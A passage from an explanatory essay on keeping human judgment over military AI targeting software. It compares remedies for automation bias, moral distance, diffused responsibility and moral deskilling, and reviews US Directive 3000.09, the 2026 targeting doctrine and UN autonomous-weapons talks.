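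Several kinds of practice involve no live risk:

- Officers can judge old files whose outcomes the army has since established, and then discuss them with an experienced reviewer.
- Officers can judge current files in parallel with the staff who make the real decision, without any power over the strike.
- Instructors can take real files and add or remove one fact, such as the clinic next door, to see whether anyone's judgment changes.
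- Exercise files can appear unannounced in the daily queue. Airport security does something similar when software projects images of fake weapons into the X-rays of real bags.

The last is the most realistic and the most dangerous. An approved exercise target must have no way of reaching a weapon, and officers must not be able to tell themselves that a suspicious file is probably a test.

### Which remedies affect which problems

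A remedy for one problem often affects the others. Most of the entries below are expected effects, because few combinations of remedy and problem have been tested in trials.

| Remedy | Automation bias | Moral distance | Felt diffusion | Moral deskilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the advice | Should fall, though good advice may lose influence too | Little effect | May fall, since she has made a decision of her own | Should slow, since every file becomes practice |
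| Prompts and warnings | Should fall at first, then wear off if they become routine | Little effect, unless they mention the people at risk | Little effect | Could slow or speed up, depending on whether they make her think or think for her |
| Experience of the software's errors | Should fall | None | May fall slightly | Corrects errors learned from the machine, not lost skill |
| Accountability for accuracy | Fell in students, not in pilots | Little effect | Should fall | Little effect without practice |
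| Fuller views of the people at risk | May fall if they reveal that the software is wrong | Should fall, with a risk of distress | Little effect | Little effect |
| News of outcomes | Should fall if it reveals errors | Should fall, with a risk of distress | May fall | Makes practice more useful |
| A named decider who can refuse | Uncertain | Little effect | Should fall | Little effect |
| More approvers | Little effect if all see the same screen | None | May rise | None |
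| Unaided practice with correction | Little effect, since experts show bias too | Little effect | Little effect | Should slow or reverse |

A responsibility gap needs its own remedies. Giving the decision to a named person who can refuse is the only remedy in the table that directly helps to close the gap, and it helps only when there are also logs and commanders who answer for their orders.

If the commander doesn't know which problem he has, having officers judge first and telling them about outcomes are probably the best places to start, because each may help with several problems. Neither helps an officer who has only fifteen seconds per file. More time is not in the table because it doesn't treat any of the four problems by itself, but most of the remedies depend on it.

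### When remedies work against one another

Requiring a signature can appear to help without reducing automation bias. The officer who signs may think that following the software is the safest way to avoid blame, because reviewers are more likely to question her for overruling a correct recommendation than for accepting a wrong one. To avoid this, they would have to treat both mistakes alike.

Adding approvers catches some errors but also spreads responsibility. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) found in *Automation bias and errors* that two-person crews followed wrong directives and missed unflagged problems as often as people working alone. The value of a second approver depends on how often the two make the same mistakes. Suppose a lone officer approves 10% of the strikes she should refuse, and sharing the decision raises each officer's rate to 16%. Both will approve only about 2.6%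 of wrongful strikes if their mistakes are unrelated, but 16% if they always make the same mistakes, which is worse than one officer alone. The second approver helps if she stops more than three in eight of the wrongful strikes the first approves.

That is more likely if she judges before she knows the first officer's decision and if she works from different material, such as a new satellite image instead of the same database entry. She will probably feel more responsible too, because she can't assume she is only confirming someone else's work.

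Unaided practice on live files lowers accuracy if the software is better than the officers. Suppose a headquarters judges 1,000 files a month, 90% correctly with the software and 85% without it. If officers judge a tenth of the files unaided, they make about five extra mistakes a month. Suppose also that without this practice, their unaided accuracy would slip to 75%. If the software then failed for a month, they would make 100 more mistakes than officers who had kept in practice. On these invented numbers, the practice prevents more mistakes than it causes if the software fails more often than one month in 20.

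However, some of the five mistakes may kill people, and it is hard to tell a family that their relatives died so that an officer could stay in practice. One solution is to let an officer who works unaided refuse a strike but not authorize one. Her mistakes would then prevent some justified strikes, which can also lead to deaths, but would not add any wrongful ones. It is better still to use old files, or to have her judge the file before she sees the advice, although these options take more staff time.

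Showing officers more of each target may conflict with the need for speed as well as with their health. Adding ten minutes of video per target won't help unless the commander also cuts the number of targets, because officers will skip the video or something else. They may, for example, learn more about each family from the video but read less of each file.

### Checking that the remedy caused the change

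Commanders usually introduce a remedy after something has gone wrong, which makes almost any remedy look effective. Suppose 30 units each judge 50 strikes that they should refuse, and every unit's true rate of wrongful approval is 10%. By chance alone, the worst-scoring unit will probably approve nine or more, an apparent rate of at least 18%. If the army sends that unit on a course and tests it again, its measured rate will probably fall back towards 10% even if the course had no effect.

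Drawing lots for which units get the remedy first, as with the software itself, would guard against this if the army tests all the units at the same time. The army should also compare how officers perform with and without the remedy, not only how they performed before it. A prompt that works because it is on the screen will stop working when the army removes it, whereas a course should have an effect without any prompt. If officers do well with the prompt and badly without it, they have a useful aid but have not regained the skill.

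Before the trial starts, the investigators should write down which result would make them drop the remedy. Otherwise, they will be tempted to pick out whatever has improved. If a commander wanted to reduce automation bias and instead finds that officers feel more responsible, he has learned something about the remedy but has not reduced the bias.

### What US rules require

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) is the main American policy on weapons that act with some independence. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Operators must be able to understand the controls, get clear feedback on the system's status and know how to switch its functions on and off. It also calls for training, realistic tests, and technology that the relevant staff can audit and explain.

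These rules address automation bias in part, because an operator who understands a system and its limits can give its output the right weight, but they do not require anyone to measure whether she does. After a weapon enters service, they call for monitoring whether it still avoids unintended attacks, but not whether its operators still judge well. On responsibility, the directive adopts the department's principle that personnel remain responsible for their use of AI, and auditable systems make it easier to find out what happened. The directive's statement of policy does not cover moral distance or include anything that would keep operators in practice at deciding without the machine.

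The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Semi-autonomous weapons and some defensive weapons that a person supervises are exempt from this approval. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, points out that the armed forces field some weapons as semi-autonomous only because of policy, although the weapons could act autonomously. The directive covers only weapon systems, so it probably doesn't apply to software that ranks targets in a headquarters, like the invented officer's. In *Defining Autonomy*, CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues that the army should treat such software as a weapon system in its own right, and that this would require a new definition.

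Vallor doubted in 2013 that the 2012 version of the directive would do much to prevent deskilling, because it was due to expire after ten years, it bound only the United States, and even weapons with a human in control were reducing the time for decisions. The 2023 version replaced it, which solved the problem of expiry but not the other two.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year. According to Small Wars Journal, the update is meant to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. That would help with diffusion of responsibility, because it concerns who has authority over a weapon, but not with the other problems. The memorandum also makes commanders accountable at every level, but that passage is about Americans' privacy and civil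 liberties, not wrongful strikes. In a letter to the defense secretary a week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked what would mitigate the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgment over force. The update was still pending when Tan wrote in July, so anyone who relies on the 2023 text will need to check whether it has been replaced.

For targeting staff, the Pentagon's unannounced revision of its targeting doctrine in April 2026 may matter more. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, says the doctrine describes a current practice in which a human in the loop initiates actions, and future systems in which AI initiates them and people monitor. It also says the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always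 in the loop for critical operational decisions.

According to Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the same report, the doctrine addresses automation bias by instructing the military to take care not to rely excessively on AI output without human control. It also has new material on reducing civilian harm, which might counteract moral distance if it leads staff to look at who lives near a target. But it calls for clear ethical guidelines without supplying them. If AI comes to initiate actions while people monitor it, officers will get less of the practice that Vallor thinks they need, even if they are careful not to over-rely on it.

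### What the United Nations has agreed

Talks at the United Nations have concentrated on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, so they do not cover most software that leaves approval to a person. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of weapon. On 5 September 2026, a group of government experts finished three years of work with a report on what a future agreement might contain.

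Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, and includes restrictions on weapons that can't comply. It also says the final version dropped references to ethical considerations and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, and its account was hard to check at the time because the report was still unpublished the next day, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Killer-Roboter* (2026).

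If the account is right, the cuts matter for two of the four problems, diffusion of responsibility and automation bias. An inquiry needs traceability to find out who knew what, and people can't give a machine's output the right weight if they don't know how reliable the machine is. A requirement for human judgment could be much broader. A government could read it as a duty to keep its officers capable of judging, which would cover moral deskilling, or as a duty to have someone press the button.

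The convention's review conference ended on 21 November. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press story, reports that countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. Seven countries had proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook, but their proposal failed. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the expert group will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one.

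| Rule | Automation bias | Moral distance | Responsibility | Moral deskilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Partly, through training and clear controls | Not addressed | Partly, through auditable systems and a principle that people remain responsible | Not addressed |
| US targeting doctrine (2026), as reported | A warning against over-reliance | Perhaps, through material on civilian harm | No guidelines of its own | Not addressed, and its plans may make it worse |
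| UN expert report (September 2026), as reported | Only through human control and judgment | Not addressed | Only through human control, since traceability is gone | Only on a generous reading of "judgment" |
| UN review conference (November 2026) | No duties yet | No duties yet | No duties yet | No duties yet |

As far as their published terms go, none of these rules requires an army to measure its officers' unaided judgment before it introduces targeting software. The expert group could add such a requirement, or restore traceability, before 2028. But the convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block either change.
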